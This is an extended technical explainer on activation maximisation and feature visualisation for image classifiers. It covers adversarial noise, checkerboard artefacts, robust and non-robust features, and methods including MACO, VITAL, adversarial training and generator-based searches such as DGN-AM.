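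In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network to see whether the adversarial patterns change with it.

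### Checkerboards in the gradient

Some of the noise comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image. A filter with a *stride* of 2 moves two pixels at a time, so it produces half as many results per row. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this makes the gradient uneven.

Take a row of seven pixels and a filter that adds up three neighbours. With stride 2 it gives three results:

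y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

y₂ = x₃ + x₄ + x₅

y₃ = x₅ + x₆ + x₇

Let the target be y₁ + y₂ + y₃. Pixels 3 and 5 each appear in two sums and the others in only one, and the gradient counts these appearances:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with stride 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With stride 2, ten steps at η = 0.1 turn a row of zeros into 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. The row now has stripes, even though the filter weights its three pixels equally. With stride 1, the gradient is uniform except at the edges. In two dimensions, the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others and the stripes become a checkerboard. Stacking several strided layers can add patterns at several scales.

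A filter four pixels wide would overlap evenly at stride 2, but the gradient could still be uneven. With weights 1, 2, 1, 2, it would alternate between 2 and 4 from one pixel to the next. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap often learn weights that cause similar patterns.

Max pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest number in each small group. The whole gradient goes to that number, and the others in the group get none, even if they were only slightly smaller. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the less regular speckle that appears alongside the checkerboards.

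They also saw the effect of stride when training one network to generate images using gradients from a second network that judges them. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the judging network's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

The gradient in the example is correct because pixel 3 does affect the target twice as much as pixel 4. But this difference comes from the spacing of the filter and would also appear in an untrained network. A checkerboard in the "bell pepper" image therefore reflects a real property of CaffeNet that is unrelated to peppers.

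Adversarial content is not always high-frequency. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that adversarial changes to the inputs of vision transformers get most of their effect from low and middle frequencies. An image without visible speckle may therefore still be adversarial for those networks.

### Does the noise show something the network has learned?

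*Feature Visualization* describes the patterns as a kind of cheating, because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. On that view, they are search errors that can be removed without losing anything. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many such patterns do occur in real images and help to predict the right class, even though people can't see them.

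They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is *robust* if this average stays positive when an adversary may make a small change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

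To test whether non-robust features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of one class, such as a dog, picked another class, such as "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the photograph as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on thousands of these pairs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

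In one version, the wrong label was random. In the other, each original class always received the same wrong label, so a new network that relied on the visible dog would learn to call dogs cats and do badly on the test. The new networks still did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones. The small changes must therefore have carried information that was also true of real cats.

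Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and added a variation. They made changes that fooled the attacked network but not four others they had trained the same way from different random starts.

| Training images, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 62.0% |
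| Changed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Random class, fooling only one network | – | 11.3% |
| Fixed wrong class, fooling only one network | – | 7.8% |

The results in the last two rows are close to chance, so the new network learned almost nothing about real photographs from those changes. Crawford and colleagues call them *adversarial bugs*, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. They are also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 86% of the altered images returned to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the false one. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that adversarial examples could have other causes, so the two papers are compatible.

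Which kind is more common depends on the size of the change. When Crawford and colleagues allowed pixels to change by 3/255, the other four networks barely responded to about 40% of the successful attacks. At 8/255 that share was 0.2%. Activation maximisation changes pixels much more, so its noise could consist mostly of patterns that other networks share. This is an extrapolation, because the attacks began from photographs, and an image that began as random noise may be in a region where even similar networks disagree. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* gives the extrapolation some support. It reports that one can train a classifier on random-noise images altered until a network is confident about their class.

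Unaltered photographs also provide evidence. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. They then blurred away fine detail and tested the ordinary network again. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the first group and, with a milder filter, rose from 0% to 31.8% on the second. Almost any disturbance would have moved the accuracies in these directions, since they began at 100% and 0% by definition, but a fall of that size suggests that the network had been relying on fine detail. Fine detail also seems to have misled it on some photographs in the second group.

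Noise may not have a meaning of its own. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from photographs that the network had misclassified because of that detail, and combined it with the coarse content of other photographs. The network gave the combined images the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. If fine detail works only together with the image around it, the noise in a synthesised image may differ from the fine detail that the network uses in photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly suggests that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are tied to meaningful ones.

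So I would not treat the noise as pure error, or as a picture of what the unit has learned.

Showing the image to other networks can partly separate bugs from features that the network really uses. A pattern that activates only the probed network is probably a bug. A pattern that also activates a retrained copy could still be a checkerboard artefact, because the copy has the same strides, so a network with a different architecture is a better test. Penalties and random transformations can suppress the noise, but Ilyas and colleagues warn that such priors also hide features that the network really uses. In their view, explanations can be both faithful and readable only if training discourages networks from relying on patterns that people can't see.

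## Removing the noise without a trained image generator

Mild methods of removing noise leave much of it behind, and methods strong enough to remove more can also remove patterns that the unit really responds to.

### Penalties on size and sharpness

The weakest remedy is a penalty on large pixel values, like the λ‖I‖² term that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013. It usually takes the form of a decay. The program subtracts the average training image, and after each gradient step it multiplies what remains by 1 − γ. If the gradient keeps pushing a pixel in one direction with strength g, the pixel settles near

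x = ηg/γ

A pixel fades back to the average unless the gradient keeps pushing it in the same direction. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues used γ = 0.01, which lets a pixel grow to about 100 times the size of a single step. Under the formula, the same decay has a stronger effect when the learning rate η is lower, so the two need tuning together. With too much decay, the whole image fades and the activation drops.

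A size penalty weakens a smooth surface as much as a fine stripe, so it doesn't target noise specifically. For example, the rows 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, −1, 1, −1 have the same sum of squares and therefore get the same penalty.

Blurring weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. After each step, the program replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 along a row, a stripe that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps 60% of its strength after one blur and 0.6% after ten. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels still has 96% after ten. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as a size penalty that grows with frequency. The user chooses the width of the blur, and Nguyen and colleagues combined a radius of 0.3 pixels with a decay of 0.001. Too much blurring softens the edges of objects. With the weights above, a sharp jump from 0 to 1 becomes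 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 after one blur, and it keeps spreading unless the gradient restores it.

*Total variation* avoids most of this damage. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, along rows and columns:

TV(x) = Σ |x_{i+1} − x_i|

A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens at once or over ten pixels, so softening an edge doesn't reduce the penalty. The stripe 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 adds 7. If the penalty squared the differences instead of taking their absolute values, the sharp jump would still add 1, but a ramp of ten equal steps would add only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the search would favour blurry edges. Setting the penalty's weight too high turns fur and grass into flat patches of colour, because fine texture is penalised as much as noise.

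In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues compared several such priors on CaffeNet, judging the results by eye. Total variation kept edges that blurring washed out, and adding random shifts to it made no visible improvement. Very heavy smoothing produced one blurry object in the centre instead of scattered fragments, so they began with heavy smoothing, then reduced it and updated the central pixels more often than those at the edge. The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments, though some still showed more than one object. ImageNet photographs also usually show a single centred object, so this method adds a layout that the unit may not need.

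Another option is a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar colour and so preserves edges better than ordinary blurring. Any of these smoothing methods can also weaken fine stripes that a unit really detects.

### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Instead of penalising sharp detail, the search can require that the image still works after a small movement. It then maximises the average activation over random transformations τ:

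x* = argmax_x E_τ[a(τ(x))]

In practice, the program draws a new transformation at each step, applies it to the image, and computes the gradient through it.

Shifts work well against the checkerboards that strides cause, because those patterns are tied to the network's grid of pixels. Suppose the gradient contains a wave that repeats every P pixels and stays fixed to this grid. Averaging the gradient over shifts of 0 and 1 pixel gives

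½ [cos(2πi/P) + cos(2π(i+1)/P)] = cos(π/P) · cos(2π(i+½)/P)

The result is the same wave, moved by half a pixel and multiplied by cos(π/P).

| Period of the wave in pixels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength after averaging | 0% | 70.7% | 92.4% | 99.5% |

So a shift of one pixel is enough to cancel the finest checkerboard while leaving broad shapes almost untouched.

Larger shifts also cancel coarser grid patterns, without necessarily blurring the object. If a channel detects pepper skin at any position, its gradient moves with the image, and undoing the shift realigns the gradients. But a single neuron at a fixed position covers a different part of the image after each shift, so large shifts smear the picture when that neuron is the target.

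Rotations and scalings move different parts of the image by different amounts. At 100 pixels from the centre, a rotation of 5 degrees moves a point by about 9 pixels, and an enlargement of 5% moves it by 5. The main setting is the range of each transformation. If the range is too wide, the image can no longer show that a unit depends on orientation or size. For example, a detector of horizontal edges can't stay active through rotations of 90 degrees, so the search would produce a compromise pattern.

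### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. For each wave, the Fourier transform gives a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which is the position of its crests. A complex number z can hold both. The search can change these numbers instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image, and w gives each wave a fixed weight. *Feature Visualization* chooses the weights so that all frequencies have equal energy in the new coordinates. In photographs, a wave's magnitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so low frequencies get large weights.

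With plain gradient ascent, the weight acts twice. It multiplies the gradient on the way back from the pixels to z, and it multiplies the change in z on the way forward to the pixels. A wave with gradient g therefore changes by ηw²g instead of ηg. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave with a period of 32 fits 7 times and a wave with a period of 2 fits 112 times. The broad wave has 16 times the weight, so it moves 256 times as far for the same gradient. (With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each number, the ratio is closer to 16.)

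The objective stays the same. As long as no weight is zero, every image is still available, and the activation it produces still depends only on its pixels. The peaks are therefore where they were before, but the search starts in a different direction and may climb a different peak. This technique is called *preconditioning*. Blurring the gradient instead of the image is another form of it, and searches that target CLIP embeddings can get a similar effect by summing images at several resolutions.

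Preconditioning may only speed up the search, or it may also act as a prior. *Feature Visualization* gives evidence for both views. The activation keeps rising as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search may not have finished. But preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy. If the weights fall too steeply with frequency, fine detail would remain undeveloped when the search stops.

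Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The program measures their correlations in the training set, writes the correlation matrix as C = LLᵀ, and searches over a vector u, where the colour is Lu. A gradient g with respect to colour then changes the colour by ηCg. If two colour channels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, becomes (1.9, 1.9), while a gradient of (1, −1), which raises one and lowers the other, becomes (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the colour difference, which slows the growth of garish colours.

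For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* ran 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. At each step it applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
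5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

This method worked well on GoogLeNet. Zhu and Cangelosi applied a similar one to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The images from all four showed red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attributed this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, but the search may be the cause.

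### MACO: fixing the strength of every frequency

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) present evidence against the search in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used the Fourier recipe to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, and compared the average magnitudes with those of photographs. The synthesised images had far more energy in the high frequencies than the photographs did. They had not seen this with older networks such as LeNet and VGG. The weights w only slow the growth of high frequencies, which seem to build up eventually in very deep networks, however many transformations the recipe includes.

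Their method, MACO, makes this impossible. It computes the average magnitude r of every wave over a set of photographs, keeps r fixed, and searches only over the phases φ:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))]

Changing a wave's phase slides it sideways but cannot make it stronger. The search can still produce a sharp edge by lining up many waves at one place. Fel and colleagues chose to vary phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

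MACO has no penalty weight to tune. The published settings are 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. Each step adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels and enlarges a random crop that covers 25% of the image on average.

The constraint requires every wave to appear at full strength somewhere in the picture, so the search can't leave the background empty and may fill it with irrelevant texture. After the search, Fel and colleagues average the size of the gradient at each pixel over all steps and make the areas with small gradients transparent. They also concede that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a misleading feature that the network relies on.

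They compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on 500 class images per network. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how far the embeddings of a set of images are from those of real photographs, so a lower FID is better. They also fed the images to six other classifiers and checked whether those classifiers named the intended class. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Probed network | FID, MACO | FID, 2017 recipe | Other classifiers, MACO | Other classifiers, 2017 recipe |
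|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (transformer) | 231 | 250 | 81% | 40% |
| ViT (transformer) | 242 | 258 | 64% | 40% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 313 | 318 | 91% | 38% |

The accuracies are stronger evidence than the FID scores. They suggest that the images contain patterns that other architectures also use, rather than quirks of a single network. The differences in FID are small, and all the images remain far from photographs.

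Fel and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On FlexiViT, dropping the crops and the noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but worsened the FID from 208 to 325. The crops and noise thus made the images more natural but lowered the activation.

The researchers recruited 191 people online for a user study. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a grey square hiding a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate a class unit more. One group saw images from the 2017 recipe, a second saw MACO images with the transparency, a third saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw no synthesised images. In a pilot study with 42 people, the control group had been right 83% of the time, often because one square covered only background, so the researchers chose less obvious positions for the squares in the main study.

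The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with transparent MACO images as in the control group, and 2.5 times as high with plain ones. Images made with the 2017 recipe gave no significant advantage over seeing none. The analysis excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, some of whom the images may have consistently misled. Participants did worse on the vision transformer than on VGG16 or ResNet-50, but that result pools all groups, including the control group, so it doesn't show that MACO works less well on transformers.

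Natural magnitudes alone are not enough to make a transformer assign an image to the intended class. Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO in the test where a vision transformer did so for only 11% of the images. On a second transformer, DINO ViT-S/8, the figure was 8% when the targets were neurons and 89% when they were SAE features.

### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximising the activation. Their search looks for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs. It has four steps:

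1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 small crops that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
2. Run them through the network and sort each channel's activations by size. Average the sorted lists over the references.
3. Sort the activations of the generated image in the same way, and compare the two lists rank by rank.
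4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences, summed over several layers.

Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 4, 6, 3 and 5 in the generated image, and the averaged reference list is 0, 0, 1, 6. The method sorts the activations and pairs 6 with 6, 5 with 1, 4 with 0, and 3 with 0. The mean squared difference is (0 + 16 + 16 + 9)/4 = 10.25, and the search reduces it by weakening three of the four spots. Covering the image with copies of a pattern no longer helps, unless the photographs repeat it too. The strong spot can still appear anywhere, because sorting discards its position.

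Matching photographs brings back the lawn mower problem, because the search also copies grass that the unit doesn't respond to. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the target unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed. In one example, the photographs for an ear detector activated one channel at the ears and another in the background, but only the activations at the ears had high relevance.

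The standard class images do not use these scores. When Görgün and colleagues added them for the mushroom class "agaric", only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that is easy to understand and one that is faithful to the network. The stem may therefore appear in the standard image because photographs of mushrooms have stems.

The search uses Adam at a learning rate of 1.0 with random shifts, plus weak penalties on size and total variation where needed. A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and a hidden unit takes two to three minutes. In the comparison below, "own accuracy" is the share of images that the probed network assigns to the intended class. In the CLIP columns, a separate CLIP model picks the class whose text description best fits the image.

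| Probed network | Own accuracy, MACO | Own accuracy, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

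VITAL scores far higher on both kinds of network. The low scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with the 92% that Yamauchi and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, though their targets were hidden neurons instead of a logit. One possible reason is that MACO optimises enlarged crops, so objects may be the wrong size when the network receives the whole image. MACO also serves as a baseline for methods based on diffusion models, and its results seem to depend heavily on such details.

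Another experiment shows how much VITAL images depend on the references. When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set for ResNet-50, CLIP accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. ResNet-50's own accuracy on the images stayed above 99.8%, so a researcher who checked only that measure would not have noticed that some references came from the wrong classes.

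For 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, the researchers compared the synthesised images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. They calculated how often a synthesised image activated the unit more than one of these photographs did, so 0.5 means a tie. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. Although the Fourier method and MACO try to maximise the activation, their images usually activated the units less than the top photographs did, perhaps because the methods' constraints and transformations limited the activation.

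In a user study, 58 volunteers gave VITAL's images the highest ratings for fitting a class name and for matching crops that activate a hidden unit. The comparison with crops favours VITAL because its search starts from such crops. Participants also described images without any hint, which is a fairer test of whether people can recognise them. Their descriptions were closer to the true class for VITAL's images than for those from MACO or DeepInversion, an older method that matches activation statistics while raising the class logit.

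A further 42 people did the task with the hidden squares. For hidden units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The test covered only nine hidden units, and Görgün and colleagues report no control group. People in the MACO pilot scored 83% without any images, so the benefit could be modest.

VITAL's failures tend to involve layout. For ResNet-50, its images of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner were hard to recognise, and its Persian cat had an unrealistic structure. For ViT-L-32, its images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show the animals.

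### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

A quite different remedy changes the network instead of the search. Adversarial training adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on the worst small change δ to each image:

min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} C(x + δ, y) ]

Here C is the error and y the correct class. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way with ε = 3 in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, alters each value by about 0.008, or two brightness steps out of 255.

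They then ran plain gradient ascent on units in the layer before the logits for 200 steps, with no penalty or transformation. They limited the image to a distance of 1,000 from its start, but this had no effect, since an all-black image and an all-white one are only √150,528 ≈ 388 apart. The images showed recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs. The same feature appeared whether the search began from noise or from a photograph, and also in the test photographs that activated the unit most. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the same search produced patterns without visible meaning. Random shifts and rotations improved the images for an ordinary VGG16, but they still looked much less clear.

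*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes generating whole pictures by raising a robust classifier's class scores. Each search started from random colours and shapes with the same averages and correlations as photographs of the class, so some of the layout comes from the data. The pictures were compared with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, using the Inception score, which is high when another classifier is confident about each picture and the set covers many classes. On ImageNet, they scored 259 and BigGAN scored 233. Their FID, for which lower is better, was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples that transfer to other networks, which inflates the Inception score.

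Robust networks can also rely on context. In one experiment, a robust classifier had learned to use the background to distinguish horses from zebras, so searches meant to turn one animal into the other changed the background instead.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their images depend only on the network, because the search uses no prior. But adversarial training introduces a prior, so the images describe a different network from the standard one. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 was 57.9% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. The classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet pictures was 45% accurate. If the standard network relies on fine patterns that people can't see, adversarial training removes much of that reliance, so the images can't reveal it.

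The loss of accuracy depends on ε. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes, which remains highly accurate and can still be used to synthesise images. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, since they can't choose how it was trained.

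## Searching a generator's inputs for the image a unit prefers

Smoothing and random shifts discourage some unnatural images, but the search can still set every pixel directly. With a trained generator, the search changes only the latent code h, which the generator maps to the image x = G(h).

Backpropagation runs from the unit to the image and then from the image to the code. For one element h_j of the code, the gradient is

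∂a/∂h_j = Σ_i (∂a/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂h_j)

The first factor is the pixel gradient, which a plain search would follow directly. The second is how much pixel i changes when h_j changes. A pattern in the pixel gradient therefore affects the code only to the extent that the generator can produce it.

Suppose a generator's code is a single number h and it gives two neighbouring pixels the same value, so that x₁ = x₂ = h. The unit computes 3x₁ − 2x₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of a pixel search adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.2 from the second, which begins a stripe and raises the activation by 1.3. The gradient for h is 3 − 2 = 1, so one step of a search on the code raises both pixels by 0.1 and the activation by only 0.1. This generator keeps out the noise, but if a unit did detect stripes, it would hide that too.

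### Training a generator to invert CaffeNet

The standard example of the method is DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), which Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 to make their candle and lawn mower images. Its generators come from an earlier project, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, in which Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained networks to invert an image classifier. The classifier, cut off at a chosen layer, acts as an encoder E that turns a photograph x into an embedding h = E(x). The generator is trained to reconstruct x from h.

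The obvious way to train it is to compare the two images pixel by pixel, but this favours blur. Suppose the photograph contains the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the embedding doesn't record exactly where they begin. If the generator draws 1, 0, 1, 0, every pixel is wrong by 1 and the squared error is 4. A flat grey of 0.5 has a squared error of only 1, although it looks nothing like stripes. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore minimised a weighted sum of three errors:

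L = λ_img ‖G(h) − x‖² + λ_feat ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(G(h))

The image error compares pixels. The feature error compares the embeddings of the two images at the fifth layer of the classifier, written C, where small shifts matter less. The adversarial error depends on a discriminator D, a further network that estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. The discriminator trains alongside the generator, so the generator has to keep improving to get its images accepted. Removing one or more errors shows what each contributes:

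| Errors in training | Images reconstructed from the sixth layer |
|---|---|
| Image only | Blurred |
| Image and adversarial | Sharp, but not the objects in the photograph |
| Image and feature | Very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial | Good, with flaws at the borders and less stable training |
| All three | Best |

As in a pixel search, the noise in the third row arises because many unnatural images have the same embedding as a natural one. The discriminator selects the natural one. Measurements confirm that pixel error is a poor guide to what the classifier responds to. Dosovitskiy and Brox scaled the pixel and embedding errors so that 100% is the error from outputting a random other photograph. Training on the image loss alone gave errors of 46% in pixels and 79% in the embedding, whereas training on all three losses together gave 55% and 48%.

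### The DGN-AM search

For DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues kept such a generator fixed and looked for the code

h* = argmax_h [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖], with λ = 0.005

Their default generator inverts CaffeNet's sixth layer, so the search has 4,096 numbers to adjust instead of 154,587 pixel values. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random code h.
2. Generate the image G(h) and run it through the probed network.
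3. Backpropagate from the target unit through the image to h.
4. Take a step along this gradient, including the small pull of the penalty towards zero.
5. Move any element of h that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit.
6. Repeat from step 2, and display the image from the final code.

The allowed range in step 5 is 0 to 3σ, with a separate σ for each element. Nguyen and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation photographs through CaffeNet, recorded each element's values, and defined σ as "one standard deviation around the mean activation". Read literally, 3σ is three standard deviations above zero, not above the mean, so an element with a standard deviation of 2 can rise to 6 whatever its mean. The floor is 0 because CaffeNet replaces negative values at this layer with zero.

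Clipping improved the images substantially. The generator was trained only on codes from photographs, so its training does not determine what it should produce when an element is fifty times its usual value. But the limits apply to each element separately, so they would allow a code that combines a high value typical of feathers with another typical of lorry wheels, even if no photograph contains both.

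The layer that a generator inverts affects the composition of the image. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for the third, fifth, sixth and seventh layers. Codes from the third and fifth layers, which are convolutional, gave highly repetitive fragments. Codes from the sixth and seventh gave coherent objects, and those from the sixth looked best.

This reverses the order for reconstructing photographs, where earlier layers do better because they keep more detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured a pixel error of 43% from the fifth layer and 55% from the sixth. But a code computed from a photograph already has its details in consistent places, while activation maximisation has to invent the whole code. Each element of a convolutional code describes a small patch of the image, so the search has to adjust the patches separately, and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin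 or four. An element of the sixth layer depends on the entire image, so changing it can move or resize a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they contain more numbers.

### Probing other networks with the same generator

Training a new generator for every probed network takes a lot of compute, so it is useful to know how well one generator works across networks. Nguyen and colleagues used the generator for CaffeNet's sixth layer to probe several other networks.

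The search produced clear images of scenes for an AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, although the generator had trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects. Images for a network that classifies human activities in video were recognisable but less sharp. That network differed from CaffeNet in both its architecture and its training data, so either could be the reason.

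The 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet were trained on ImageNet, like CaffeNet, so a difference in training data can't explain differences in their images. The images for GoogLeNet were worse than those for CaffeNet, and the images for ResNet, whose architecture is less similar to CaffeNet's, were worse still. Both networks are also deeper than CaffeNet, and the gradient may deteriorate on its way through them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between a mismatched generator and a poor gradient. In either case, a less clear image for ResNet is weak evidence that ResNet has learned less clear features, which limits the use of DGN-AM for comparing architectures.

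The method also worked on hidden units, but it produced poor images of human and animal faces. People had labelled one unit in the scene network a detector of television screens, and the images generated for it also showed people on television.

The images for CaffeNet's classes became clearer as its accuracy rose over the first 200,000 training steps. Those for "swimming trunks" showed people against blue ocean early on and the garment itself by about step 300,000. Versions trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, with validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, gave worse images than the version trained on all of it, which reached 57.4%. Within one network, however, the classes with the lowest accuracy had images as good as the rest, so a clear image for a class doesn't indicate that the network classifies it well. Nguyen and colleagues think the network confuses these low-accuracy classes with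 near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Nguyen and colleagues synthesised 160-frame videos for the activity network, and successive frames did not join up smoothly, which suggested that the network ignores frame order. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's classifications hardly changed.

### Settings chosen for how the images look

Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, the number of steps and the learning rate by trying random combinations and keeping those that produced the best-looking images. Activation did not correlate with recognisability, so it would have been a poor basis for the choice.

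The run with the highest activation may produce an unreadable image, so a user who keeps the clearest image may discard others that activate the unit more. The published images are clear partly because of this selection, so their clarity is weak evidence that the network's own features are clear. When the same group later reran DGN-AM with a constant learning rate, the images looked slightly worse than the originals.

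It seems safest to fix the settings before looking at the units of interest, to show the results of several random starts, and to report each image's activation next to those of the photographs that activate the unit most. A unit whose images stay unreadable may still respond to something simple that this generator can't produce at these settings. To test how much of a clear image comes from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues used networks trained on deliberately altered photographs.

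### Plug and Play Generative Networks: adding a prior on the code

DGN-AM tends to produce the same image over and over. For "cardoon", a plant related to the artichoke, different random starts all led to close-ups of a flowering plant on a green background. These closely resembled the nine training photographs that activate the unit most, but did not show the variety of the class as a whole. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) proposed a remedy and a probabilistic interpretation of activation maximisation.

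Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and p(c | x) the probability that the classifier gives to class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the class is

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

Suppose a common picture of a candle has p(x) = 0.02 and p(c | x) = 0.9, a rarer one has p(x) = 0.01 and p(c | x) = 0.99, and a noise image has p(x) close to zero and p(c | x) = 1. Maximising p(c | x) alone selects the noise image. Maximising the product p(x)p(c | x) always selects the common candle, since 0.018 is more than 0.0099. *Sampling* draws images in proportion to the product, so it produces more variety, with the common candle appearing about 65% of the time, the rarer one about 35%, and the noise hardly ever.

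To sample in practice, the search follows the gradient of the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and adds random noise at each step:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

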